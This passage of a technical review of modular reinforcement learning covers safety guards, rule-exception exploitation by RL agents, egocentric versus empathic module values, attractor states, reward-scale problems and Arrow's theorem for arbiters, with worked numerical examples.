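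A lawful action may also lead to an unavoidable violation later. For example, a car can legally enter a junction and then have nowhere legal to stop because of the traffic ahead. A supervisor that checks only the next action will not detect this, whereas a learned violation value includes later consequences. Alcaraz recommends not discounting these values when a task has a fixed end, so that distant violations count in full.

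### What the guard assumes about later actions

A guard may rate an action as safe on the assumption that the guard will also choose the actions that follow. Walking along a cliff edge is safe if a cautious module controls every later step, but less safe if the task module chooses those steps to finish quickly. The lava shield relies on this assumption when it calculates the smallest achievable probability of falling into the lava.

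With a limit of zero, the assumption does no harm if the model is right. A risk-free action leads only to states in which another risk-free action is available, and the shield allows only risk-free actions. With a limit of 1%, however, the agent may take a new 1% risk at every step. After 100 such steps, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this by training the safety critic on what the combined agent does, including the safety module's takeovers, so the critic's estimates reflect the risks that the task module will take. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) explains that an untrained task module can't avoid danger, so a critic that expects this module to act next will overestimate the risk of almost everything and make the agent too cautious.

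### Working at the edge of the rules

A task module will do whatever earns the most reward within the limits the guard sets. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi world, waiting before the pickup carried no penalty, and the taxi was allowed to exceed the speed limit in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast, and it earned the highest possible reward without committing any violations. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and also gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram could make itself late by waiting at a stop to collect more passengers, and then speed.

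His remedy adds a goal between obeying the rules and earning reward. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises behaviour that is allowed only because the agent triggered an exception to the rules, and then maximises reward. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another action would have made the exception less likely. By this test the tram is responsible, but a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road is not.

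Alcaraz tried this on six cases. Maximising reward alone produced the desired behaviour in one case, and the basic remedy produced it in four. A version that also prefers fully compliant routes to a goal succeeded in five. The most permissive version succeeded in all six, because it also lets the agent benefit from an exception that arose while the agent was pursuing another legitimate goal. The cases are tiny and have no chance events, and Alcaraz decided what counted as correct, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it. The last two versions also need someone to specify which states count as goals.

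Learned guards have a similar weakness even without written exceptions. The task module searches for the highest-reward action that the guard allows, so it will tend to find dangerous, high-reward actions that the guard misclassifies as safe. Overriding the task module when the guard is uncertain, as Shithil and Liu do, prevents some of these failures.

### Too much caution

Giving a safety module strict priority may also prevent the agent from doing anything useful. Almost every movement of a house robot carries a small risk of bumping into someone. If standing still has the lowest risk, strict priority will keep the robot from moving, however dirty the floor gets. Allowing some slack or setting a risk threshold solves this, but the designer then has to accept some risk to get the task done, which strict priority was supposed to rule out.

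A threshold such as "no more than a 1% chance of a collision" is still easier to discuss and check than a penalty that sets how many crumbs one collision is worth, and it doesn't change when the designer rescales the task rewards. It may also need less precise tuning. When Shithil and Liu moved both of their thresholds up or down by 20%, the USB robot's success rate changed by less than 5%.

A safety module that forbids unfamiliar actions can also stop itself from learning, because the agent collects no data that could show those actions to be safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* keeps updating its shield from new experience, but this requires some exploration beyond the permitted actions, which makes the agent temporarily less safe. Collecting the data beforehand under human supervision avoids some of that risk. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough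 for good performance.

### Errors in the guard's model

Even giving a safety module absolute priority protects only against the dangers it detects. In familiar conditions, Shithil and Liu's safety critic detected 82% of the unsafe attempts with the USB connector. When they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it detected only 57%. They say their method can't guarantee zero violations.

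A safety module may recognise danger and still fail to prevent a violation. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so it had either taken over too late or chosen bad actions. They suggest that the system could call a human supervisor at that point, but this would help only where events are slow enough for a person to react.

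Mathematical guarantees depend on similar conditions. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected cost of violations exceeds the budget by at most a certain margin. This margin halves with four times as much data, but grows if the data cover few of the situations that the new policy will meet. The proof applies to the policy at the end of the safety phase. They assume that the policy stays safe during later training for reward, with help from the penalty.

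A safety or ethics module may also predict perfectly and have the wrong goal. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a test problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but can ask before acting. The "true" ethical reward is 1 for baking in one state and 3 for killing three people in the other, so the best policy is to ask and then follow the answer. Under this reward, killing three people is sometimes the morally right action, and an ethics module trained on it would use its priority to make the agent kill them.

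## What a module assumes about who will act next

Every module needs an assumption about who will choose later actions. Its Q-values predict its own future reward, but other modules will choose many of the actions that determine that reward.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares three assumptions a module can make about who will choose later actions, in agents that add up their modules' values. An egocentric module assumes that it will choose every later action itself. An agnostic module assumes that later actions will be random, and an empathic module assumes that the whole agent, including its arbiter and all its modules, will choose them.

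### One update rule for each assumption

The three assumptions differ only in how a module's learning target values the new state, s′:

| Values | Who acts next | Target for Qᵢ(s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | the module itself | rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′,b) |
| Agnostic | nobody in particular | rᵢ + γ × average of Qᵢ(s′,b) |
| Empathic | the whole agent | rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′,a*) |

The maximum and the average are taken over every action b available in s′, and a* is the action with the largest sum of Q-values over all modules. Suppose a step gives a module no reward, γ is 0.9, and the module values the three actions in the new state at 10, 4 and 1. If the arbiter chooses the action worth 4 because of the other modules' values, the egocentric target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the agnostic target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the empathic target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

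The egocentric rule is ordinary Q-learning. The empathic rule is close to GM-Sarsa, but GM-Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes exploratory. The empathic rule uses a* even while the agent explores, so its values describe how the agent will behave once it stops exploring.

With agnostic values, a module can ignore the other modules' parts of the state and still correctly predict its own rewards for an agent that acts at random, because random behaviour doesn't depend on the other modules. The sum over modules is then also correct for such an agent. Choosing the action with the largest sum does at least as well as acting at random, but it may fall far short of the best policy. Even so, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a deep network with a separate output for each reward, used agnostic values for the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

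### Why Sarsa modules find the best policy

Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa modules reach a globally optimal policy. This is because, when the conditions for an exact sum hold and every module observes the full state, the modules' updates add up to the update of a monolithic Sarsa agent, so the modular agent has the same guarantee.

It also inherits the conditions, which are those for Q-learning plus the requirement that exploration gradually fade out. Otherwise the agent learns the best policy for an agent that keeps making exploratory mistakes. In the first version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues prove a matching result for the empathic rule. With full states, its updates add up to those of a monolithic Q-learner.

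Q-learning modules fail because each one's target contains its own maximum. Adding the targets gives

r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(s′,b)

where r is the total reward, but a monolithic Q-learner with the same values would use

r + γ max Σ Qᵢ(s′,b)

The first expression uses each module's own best action in s′, although the body can carry out only one action. It is therefore at least as large as the second, and the two are equal only if a single action is best for every module. Suppose food lies to the north and water to the south, each is worth 10 to its own module, and going the other way is worth 0 to that module. The first expression then gives the new state a value of 20, and the second gives it 10.

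The overestimate is largest where the modules disagree most, so an agent with egocentric values is drawn towards states in which its goals still conflict, and away from actions that would settle the conflict. An overestimate that was the same everywhere wouldn't change which action has the largest sum.

Russell and Zimdars illustrated their results in two domains that require coordinated behaviour, which Laroche and colleagues list as racing and scheduling.

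Individual modules' values can be wrong even when their sum is correct, since errors in two modules could cancel out. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, needed correct values for each module because they wanted to explain an agent's choices by showing which rewards favoured them. They proved that under the empathic rule, with values stored in tables and the usual conditions for Q-learning, every module's values converge to the rewards it will receive under the optimal policy. Because a* keeps changing early in learning, they first had to show that a standard convergence argument applies after a finite number of updates.

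### Three goals at the ends of three arms

A small example shows how much damage the overestimate can do. Three corridors, each two steps long, lead north, east and west from a central square. Each corridor ends at a goal worth 1, which the agent can collect once. Each goal has its own module. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent may also stay where it is.

The reward arrives with the step that reaches the goal, so a module values a goal one step away at 1, two steps away at 0.9 and three steps away at 0.81. The egocentric values are:

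| Position | Action | North | East | West | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | stay | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 2.430 |
| Centre | enter the north arm | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.358 |
| One step along the north arm | go back | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 2.430 |
| One step along the north arm | stay | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.358 |
| One step along the north arm | go on | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 2.312 |

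At the centre, staying has the largest sum, so the agent never leaves by choice. If an exploratory move takes it one step into an arm, going back has the largest sum, even though a reward is one step ahead.

No policy could earn the 2.43 that the modules predict. The best tour collects the goals on the second, sixth and tenth steps, so it is worth

0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ = 0.900 + 0.590 + 0.387 = 1.878 (after rounding)

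The egocentric sum is too high because each module's prediction assumes the agent will walk straight to that module's goal. Staying delays all three predicted walks by one step. Entering the north arm shortens one walk but lengthens the other two, which lowers the sum below that for staying.

The trap doesn't depend on the exact discount factor. For any γ, staying is worth 3γ² and entering an arm is worth γ + 2γ³. Staying wins if

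3γ² > γ + 2γ³

Dividing by γ and moving everything to one side gives

(2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0

which is true for every γ between 0.5 and 1. The same calculation one step along an arm shows that going back beats going on only if γ is above about 0.71. Between 0.5 and 0.71, one exploratory step into an arm is thus enough to free the agent.

With only two goals left, the agent enters an arm at any discount factor, because entering is worth γ + γ³ and staying is worth 2γ². The difference, γ(1 − γ)², is always positive. An agent could therefore pass a test with two goals but stop moving when its designer adds a third.

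On-policy values remove the trap because they include only rewards that the agent will collect. Suppose the modules start learning the values of the frozen agent's own policy, ignoring exploration. Staying forever earns nothing, so all three values for staying at the centre fall to 0. One step along an arm, going back also leads to nothing, while going on earns 1 immediately, so the agent learns to go on. Entering the arm is then worth at least 0.9, and the agent leaves the centre. Once the values settle, entering an arm has its true value of 1.878, and staying for one step before starting the tour is worth 0.9 × 1.878 = 1.690.

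Agnostic values also keep the agent from getting stuck. A random walker has some chance of reaching a goal from any position, so its expected reward is above zero as long as any goal remains. An agent that chooses the action with the largest sum of agnostic values must do at least as well as the random walker, so it cannot stand still forever, which would earn no reward.

### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state such as the central square an attractor. A state s is an attractor if

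max Σ Qᵢ(s,a) < γ Σ max Qᵢ(s,a)

where the Q-values are egocentric and the maximum on the left leaves out the action of staying put. The left side is the best sum that any move offers. The right side is the sum for losing one turn and then, impossibly, letting every module have its favourite action. For the central square, the two sides are 2.358 and 2.43. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is an attractor exactly when an egocentric agent would choose to stay there if it could.

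The goals in an attractor don't have to be equally good, unlike the choices in the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Suppose goals worth 1 and 1.5 are each one step away in opposite directions, and reaching either ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, staying is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, more than either goal. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because staying has a strictly higher value.

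Forbidding the agent to stand still doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent is in a two-by-two square of cells with eight pieces of fruit around it. From each cell, two pieces are one step away. With γ at 0.9, the modules' values sum to 6.21 for eating one of these and 6.50 for moving to a neighbouring cell in the square. The agent faces the same choice in the new cell, so it keeps moving within the square and never eats.

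Some tasks can't contain attractors. Laroche and colleagues call a module progressive if no action is ever worse for it than losing one turn:

Qᵢ(s,a) ≥ γ max Qᵢ(s,b)

Adding these inequalities over all modules contradicts the definition of an attractor, so an agent with only progressive modules has no attractors. Scheduling can meet this condition, because working on one job usually only delays the others. A scheduling agent that meets it will keep completing jobs, though not necessarily in the best order. Navigation breaks the condition, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another, which delays the second module by two turns, while staying put would delay it by one. In the three-arm example, the east module's value for staying is 0.81, but its value for entering the north arm is only 0.729.

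For navigation, a low discount factor can rule out attractors. Suppose the agent can undo every move and no move has a negative reward. With k possible moves, no state is an attractor if

γ ≤ 1/(k − 1)

To see why, group the modules by the move each one prefers, and add up the values within each group. Let M be the largest of these totals and R the sum of all the others. Staying is worth γ(M + R). The move preferred by the largest group is worth at least M + γ²R, because the remaining modules can at worst undo it and start again two steps later. The move therefore beats staying by at least

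(1 − γ)(M − γR)

Each of the other k − 1 groups has a total of at most M, so R is at most (k − 1)M, and the limit on γ keeps the difference from falling below zero. The limit is 1/2 for three arms, which matches the calculation above, and 1/3 for four directions. This is a severe restriction, because at γ = 1/3 a reward ten steps away loses more than 99.99% of its value.

### Frozen agents in two games

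Laroche and colleagues tested the three assumptions in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, earns 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 whenever one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. At the start of each game, each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding fruit, so a perfect player would average 37.5 points. A game ends after 300 steps or when the fruit is gone.

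The full game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for a table. The modular agents had one module for each possible fruit position and one for each ghost. Each fruit module observed only the player's position, while each ghost module observed the player and its own ghost. The arbiter added the values from all the ghost modules and from the fruit modules whose fruit was still there. Training lasted a million steps, with 80 test games after every 20,000 steps.

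The egocentric agent with γ at 0.9 went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost competently but barely outscored a simple linear Q-learner with the same inputs. With γ at 0.4, the egocentric agent had the best results of all. It played almost perfectly and tended to finish about 20 steps sooner than the others. The empathic agent with γ at 0.9 came close to the same score after only 200,000 steps of training, though it had trouble with the last few pieces of fruit. The agnostic agent was too cautious around the ghosts and rarely ate all the fruit. A standard deep Q-network stopped improving at about 20 points.

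The low discount factor worked because fruit is everywhere in this game, so the player can do well by heading for the nearest piece and rarely needs to value anything far away. Laroche and colleagues then added random noise to every module's reward at each step. The empathic agent now beat the egocentric one, even when the noise in the empathic agent's rewards had 100 times the variance. With γ at 0.4, a piece of fruit ten steps away is worth 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003, which even slight noise can hide. With γ at 0.9, it is worth 0.39. The two agents differ in discount factor as well as in assumption, so the higher discount factor probably explains much of the improvement. But an egocentric agent can't use that discount factor, because it would freeze.

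Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasure chests. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a chest ends the episode. They gave each type of reward its own module and compared the egocentric rule with the empathic rule and a version of Sarsa. Over five training runs, only the egocentric rule failed to learn the optimal policy.

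The egocentric agent reached the square just below the better treasure chest and then walked into the wall until time ran out. The modules' separate values explain this behavior. The treasure module predicted nearly the same reward whether the agent took the treasure now or one step later. The gold module predicted some gold after any move except taking the treasure, which ended the episode. Hitting the wall therefore had the highest summed value, because it seemed to keep both rewards available. The egocentric agent also became steadily worse at Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, while the other two methods learned to land safely.

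### What empathic values require

An empathic module can predict its own rewards only if it can predict what the whole agent will do. In the three-arm example, suppose the agent visits the north goal first and the east goal second. When the agent is at the centre, the east goal is worth 0.590 if the north goal remains, because the agent will go north first, and 0.9 once the north goal is gone. The east module must therefore observe which other goals are left. An egocentric module has to distinguish only the agent's seven possible positions while its own goal remains. An empathic one may need four times as many states, because each of the other two goals can be present or gone. With 20 other goals, it would need about a million times as many.

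Designers split agents into modules largely to avoid such tables. Laroche and colleagues therefore let each module observe only its own part of the state, although their proof of optimality then no longer applies and even convergence is uncertain. They report never seeing learning fail to converge. The missing information may still explain the Pac-Boy agent's trouble with the last fruit. A fruit module learned most of its values while plenty of other fruit drew the player elsewhere, so those values probably reflected a longer wait for the player than the module would face once its own fruit was one of the last.

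The framework in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff, 2016) helps explain why convergence becomes uncertain. An arrow runs from one learner to another whenever the second learner's values depend on the first one's policy. If the arrows never form a loop, Q-learning converges, because the learners that depend on no others settle first, then those that depend only on them, and so on. If there is a loop, each learner in it may keep changing in response to the others.

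The values of egocentric and agnostic modules don't depend on what other modules prefer, whereas those of empathic modules normally all depend on one another. Van Seijen and colleagues break these circular dependencies by having a learner assume a fixed policy for the others, which in the simplest case is random. This guarantees convergence, but the result is only as good as the assumed policy. Empathic modules with full states avoid the convergence problem because their sum behaves like a single learner, but this no longer holds when their states are partial.

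Empathic values also go out of date when the set of modules changes. If a designer removes the north module, the agent may go east first, and the east module's value at the centre should rise from 0.590 to 0.9. Until the east module relearns this value, it will compete too weakly against any new module. Its egocentric value would have been 0.9 from the start. Humphrys designed W-learning with such changes in mind. Each module learns its Q-values once and keeps them, and only its W-values have to adapt when its competitors change.

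Egocentric values are also easier to learn. For five pieces of fruit on an open grid, the true value of a position depends on the best of 120 possible collection orders, while the egocentric sum depends only on the five distances. Laroche and colleagues trained identical neural networks on 1,000 examples of each kind of value. The true values would have produced a better policy if the network had learned them perfectly, but with so few examples, the network trained on egocentric values collected fruit more efficiently. Its advantage tended to disappear as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors became common.

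A designer can use different assumptions for different modules. Laroche and colleagues report very good results in Pac-Boy, even with a high discount factor, when the ghost modules were egocentric and the fruit modules empathic. Ghost modules only push the player away from something, so they don't create attractors by themselves. Their assumption that they will have control is also nearly true when it matters, since a penalty of 10 outweighs any fruit nearby. Empathic ghost modules can't predict the player's next moves, which makes them overcautious. The result suggests using egocentric values for modules that will have control in an emergency, and empathic values for modules that must regularly yield control. But Laroche and colleagues give no scores for this mixture and tried it in only one game.

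### Future control in W-learning

W-learning uses egocentric Q-values, so its estimates of loss also assume that the module will have control in the future. A W-value measures how much reward a module would lose if it lost control for one step and then had control forever after.

If the agent enters the east arm, the north module's estimated loss is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, which assumes that the agent will turn round immediately. The real loss may be much higher. It is 0.9 − 0.590 = 0.310 if the agent collects the east goal and then goes north, 0.513 if it visits the north goal last, and the full 0.9 if it never goes north. Two modules can thus have the same W-value even if one loses only once and the other will lose many times in a row.

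W-learning still avoids the three-arm trap, because it carries out only actions that some module proposes, and no module proposes staying still. The agent therefore enters an arm whichever module wins at the centre. One step along the north arm, the north module would lose 0.19 if the agent went back, while the others would each lose 0.154 if it went on. So in negotiated W-learning, the north module wins and the agent collects that module's goal.

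Humphrys's pure rule, which examines every action and minimises the largest loss, does worse. With egocentric values, the largest losses are:

| Position | Stay | Move towards the north goal | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.090 | 0.171 | – |
| One step along the north arm | 0.100 | 0.154 | 0.190 |

Under the pure rule, the agent stays put in both positions. At the centre, this happens for any discount factor between 0 and 1, even with only two goals, because losing one turn is always less bad for a module than moving a step in the wrong direction. Under greatest mass, the agent does move when the discount factor is low or only two goals are left. This counts against Humphrys's preference for the pure rule over negotiation. In a task like this one, the ability to find compromises that no module proposed is a weakness, because standing still looks like the best compromise.

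Using empathic Q-values in W-learning would make its losses more realistic, but the modules would have to relearn their Q-values whenever the competition changed, a step Humphrys's design avoids. The learning would also become circular, because the Q-values and the winning module in each state would depend on each other. Russell and Zimdars's result doesn't guarantee that this process would end in a good policy, because it applies to an arbiter that picks the action with the largest sum of Q-values.

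## Whether modules' values can be compared on one scale

A module can predict its future rewards perfectly and still express them in units that no other module uses. The units don't matter while the module acts alone, but they can decide which action a modular agent takes. In the three-module example, simple changes to one module's values have these effects on the chosen action:

| Change | Highest-value rule | Negotiated W-learning | Greatest mass |
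|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Double A's values | 1 or 4 (tie) | 1 | 1 |
| Double B's values | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 17 from C's values | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Doubling A's values raises the sum for action 1 to 38, against 30 for action 3. Doubling B's values raises its loss under action 1 from 8 to 16, more than the 9 that A loses under action 3, so B wins the negotiation. Even without doubling, greatest mass switches to action 1 once A's values grow by more than a ninth, and negotiated W-learning always ends at action 3 once B's values grow by more than a quarter.

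The highest-value rule compares the levels of the modules' values, so the modules must share a unit and a zero point. W-learning and greatest mass compare only gaps between values, so they need a common unit but no common zero point. A learned switch needs neither, because it receives only the modules' preferred actions.

### More strength, same behaviour

Multiplying all of a module's rewards by the same positive number makes it stronger without changing what it would do alone. Humphrys proves this for any set of rewards, and the reason is easiest to see with two. Suppose a module receives r for a good event and a smaller reward, r₀, on every other step. Let N(a) be the discounted number of good events it expects after action a, so that an event t steps away counts as γᵗ. Then:

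Q(s,a) = r₀/(1 − γ) + N(a) × (r − r₀)

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = [N(a) − N(b)] × (r − r₀)

The module prefers whichever action leads to more good events, whatever the two rewards are. The size of its preference is proportional to the difference between them, r − r₀. In W-learning, a module with rewards of 8 and 5 is therefore stronger than one with the same goal and rewards of 2 and 0, which is stronger than one with rewards of 10 and 9.

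The term r₀/(1 − γ) is the same for every action, so it disappears from the gaps. Under W-learning, rewards of 1.5 and 1.1 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0.4 and 0. Under the highest-value rule, however, the first pair makes every value 2.75 higher when γ is 0.6. Module C's extra 17 points could arise in the same way, from a reward of 1.7 on every step with γ at 0.9. This equivalence holds only if the task never ends. If some actions end it, a positive reward on every step also lowers the value of those actions relative to the others.

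With three or more reward levels, the designer has to multiply them all by the same factor to change a module's strength without changing its policy. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 on each of the next five steps, and another brings nothing for four steps and a large reward on the fifth. Both lead to the same rewards afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the module chooses the second action only if the large reward exceeds about 6.24. Raising only that reward from 5 to 7 therefore changes the module's own policy as well as its strength.

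Humphrys used the multiplication rule to save training time. He trained each module's Q-values once, with a reward of 1, and multiplied them by each strength he wanted to test. He could not do this with the W-values, because a stronger module may win control in some states and so change the losses of all the others. The shortcut also does not work for GM-Sarsa, because its values depend on the agent's policy and therefore on every module's strength.

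### Units and priorities

One module's rewards may be 100 times larger than another's only because its programmer measured distance in centimetres and a colleague used metres. A designer may also choose a larger value deliberately, for example by setting the penalty for meeting a predator at 10 instead of 0.1 so that the robot takes more care. The arbiter should ignore the difference in scale in the first case and act on it in the second, but the reward values alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

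Equal rewards don't guarantee equal strength either. With γ at 0.9, the values of two actions can differ by up to 10 in a module that receives a reward of 1 on every step while some condition lasts, but by at most 1 in a module that receives the same reward for a single event. The first module can therefore be ten times as strong as the second, even if the designer meant to treat them equally.

### An impossibility theorem for arbiters

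Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no arbiter can avoid this problem entirely. They treat the modules as voters and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions that a good arbiter should meet:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
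| Universality | The rule works for any set of modules, whatever their values |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the agent takes it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two actions depends only on the modules' values for those two |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying one module's values by a positive number doesn't change the choice |
| Non-dictatorship | No module always gets its way |

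With two actions, a majority vote meets all five conditions, apart from ties. With three or more actions, no rule does.

The proof first shows that the arbiter can't use the sizes of the values. By independence, the arbiter has to rank two actions using only the two values that each module gives them. Rescaling and shifting can turn any such pair, say 10 and 1, into any other pair in the same order, say 2 and 1. If neither operation may affect the outcome, the arbiter can use only the order, so Q-values give it no more information than ranked ballots would.

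Majority voting among modules can produce a cycle. Suppose one module ranks three actions 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three modules prefer action 1 to action 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so the vote has no winner. Arrow showed that every other rule based on rankings also breaks one of his fairness conditions.

The scale condition in the table covers only multiplying a module's values by a constant, but the argument also needs it to cover adding one. If no values are negative, an arbiter can multiply the modules' values for each action instead of adding them. In the three-module example, the products are 170, 342, 171 and 0, so the agent takes action 2. Doubling A's values doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. But adding 10 to all of A's values makes the agent take action 3, so the rule depends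 on where each module's zero lies. The rule also fails with penalties, because two negative values have a positive product.

### Which condition to give up

A designer can give up universality and use only modules whose rewards already share a unit. The delivery robot that earns money from three customers needs no rule for combining money with anything else. This approach doesn't help Simpkins, who wants programmers to combine modules written by strangers, because those modules' rewards may not share a unit.

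Greatest mass violates scale invariance but meets the other four conditions. Humphrys also accepts a common scale and sees little drawback in it, since a designer has to adjust the modules' rewards relative to one another anyway to get a good combination. The theorem is not an argument against an agent whose reward scales already reflect what its designer wants.

Strict priority violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition. If a guard module always comes first and the task module only breaks its ties, the guard is a dictator, and the agent doesn't have to compare the two modules' rewards. Simpkins and Isbell also say they relax this condition, by treating their trained arbiter as a special module that may dictate. They add that the other properties will then still hold "by Arrow's theorem", but the theorem shows only that the five conditions can't all hold together, not that a particular arbiter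 meets the other four. Their arbiter does meet scale invariance.

Bhat and colleagues propose to treat arbitration as scheduling, with explicit trade-offs between goals. A simple schedule might give module A half of the time steps and B and C a quarter each. Doubling A's rewards would not change these shares. But the schedule ignores differences in what is at stake, so module C would get its quarter even in states where losing control would barely reduce its rewards. It also can't produce compromises such as action 2. The designer has to decide how much time each goal deserves and in which situations, which the modules' values were supposed to settle automatically.

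### Equal votes for different people

The scale problem is more serious when rewards come from people. Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* describes a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident rewards it by turning a dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large should not get twice as much control, and residents who know they are training the system will try to exploit it.

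Shelton's algorithm gives every person the same total influence, which it can concentrate on the situations that matter most to that person. The agent's policy in each situation is an average of people's votes, weighted by how much influence each person has there. The algorithm sets each person's votes to maximise that person's average reward, given everyone else's votes, and repeats this until no vote changes. It compares each person's rewards under different policies, but never compares one person's rewards with another's.

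Shelton tested the method on a track with two loops that meet at one point. One source gave a reward for passing a door on the left loop, and the other for passing a door on the right. The agent learned to pick a loop at random at the meeting point and go all the way round, so it regularly collected rewards from both sources. An agent that maximised the sum of the rewards would have gained nothing by leaving the loop it started on. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies would have been worse still, because the agent would have spent most of its time wavering near the meeting point.

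Votes are a poor record of what people want, because they depend on who else is voting. Suppose one person wants only programme 1 and another wants an equal mix of programmes 1 and 2. The second person's best vote is entirely for programme 2, because the two votes together then produce the equal mix. If the first person left, that vote would produce programme 2 all the time. Shelton's algorithm therefore stores each person's preferences separately and recalculates the votes whenever someone joins or leaves.

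He also says that no source could do better by misreporting its rewards. This is true if the other votes stay fixed, but a false report may change them. Giving every source equal influence treats them all as equally important. That suits residents who share a television much better than the modules of a house robot, where putting out a fire should count for more than reaching the plug.

### Dividing by the spread

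An arbiter can remove differences in scale by dividing each module's values by their range, which is the gap between its best and worst actions. If every module's worst action counts as 0 and its best as 1, the three-module example becomes:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
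| Sum | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.13 |

The agent takes action 3, and doubling A's rewards no longer changes this. However, the method violates the independence condition instead. Suppose the agent gains a fifth action, worth 0 to A, −11 to B and 17 to C. No module prefers it, and it has the lowest sum. But it widens B's range from 8 to 20, so B's preference for action 3 over action 2 shrinks from 0.75 to 0.30. Adding an action the agent would never choose therefore switches its choice from action 3 to action 2.

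Dividing by the range in each state also hides how much the state matters. Module C's values differ by only 3 points, but after the division its preferences count as much as A's, which differ by 10. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same fault. Humphrys points out that if there are only two actions, the better one is always one standard deviation above the average, however large the gap between them. Using one divisor for all of a module's states would avoid this, because its important states would keep their larger gaps.

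His main objection is that scaling prevents the designer from making a module stronger. If the designer multiplies a module's values by 10, their standard deviation also grows tenfold, so dividing by it cancels the change. The modules are still unequal, since they win some competitions and lose others, but the designer can no longer adjust the inequality. The objection applies only if scaling is the last step. A designer can divide each module's values by their standard deviation to remove the arbitrary units, then multiply the result by a weight for how much the goal matters, though someone still has to choose that weight.

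Deep networks raise a related problem during learning. Suppose a network has several heads, meaning separate outputs, each of which estimates the value for one reward. A head with targets in the thousands causes much larger corrections than a head with targets near 1, so it can dominate the layers that they share. Pop-Art, a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of a head's targets and trains the head on

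(target − μ)/σ

The actual value is σ times the head's output, plus μ. When μ and σ change, the method adjusts the head's final weights so that the actual value stays the same. For example, when μ is 10 and σ is 5, an output of 2 represents a value of 20. If μ rises to 12 and σ to 8, the output becomes (20 − 12)/8 = 1, which still represents 20.

Pop-Art can even out how well the heads learn, but their unnormalised values keep the original reward scales. An arbiter that adds these values is as sensitive to the scales as before. If it adds the normalised outputs instead, each module's influence will drift during training as Pop-Art updates σ, without any decision by the designer.

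### Choosing the weights

Someone who can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it may set the weights by hand. Humphrys describes a designer who watches the robot, slowly increases the gap between a neglected module's rewards, and lets the modules compete again. This works for a few modules whose effects are easy to see. For larger collections, he used the genetic search that found the house robot's reward strengths, but that search required a score for the whole robot.

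In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a reward function as a weighted sum of small components, which they call modules although a single learner receives the total. A language model writes the components and proposes weights. The system combines the proposed weights with a measure of how closely each component's reward rose and fell with task performance during training. On 17 simulated robot tasks, the full method outperformed earlier ones by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. These gains also come from rewriting and reusing components, so they don't measure the benefit of the weights alone.

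Multiplying a component's rewards by 100 doesn't change their correlation with performance, so the part of the weight based on correlation doesn't correct for the larger numbers. MLREF relies on the language model to detect an unsuitable scale and change the component's code. A component's rewards can also rise with performance without causing the improvement.

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an arbiter to give each module a new weight between 0 and 1 in each state. The arbiter is rewarded for the whole task. The agent takes the action with the largest weighted sum of Q-values. In the three-module example, weights of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 1 for C give sums of 22.2, 22.6, 21.3 and 20.4 for actions 1 to 4, so the agent takes action 2. If someone doubles A's rewards, the arbiter can learn to halve A's weight.

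Gupta and colleagues found that their method was highly robust to mismatched scales in the bunny's world and in a racing task. Like other trained arbiters, it needs a separately written overall reward.

### Separate normalisation for language models

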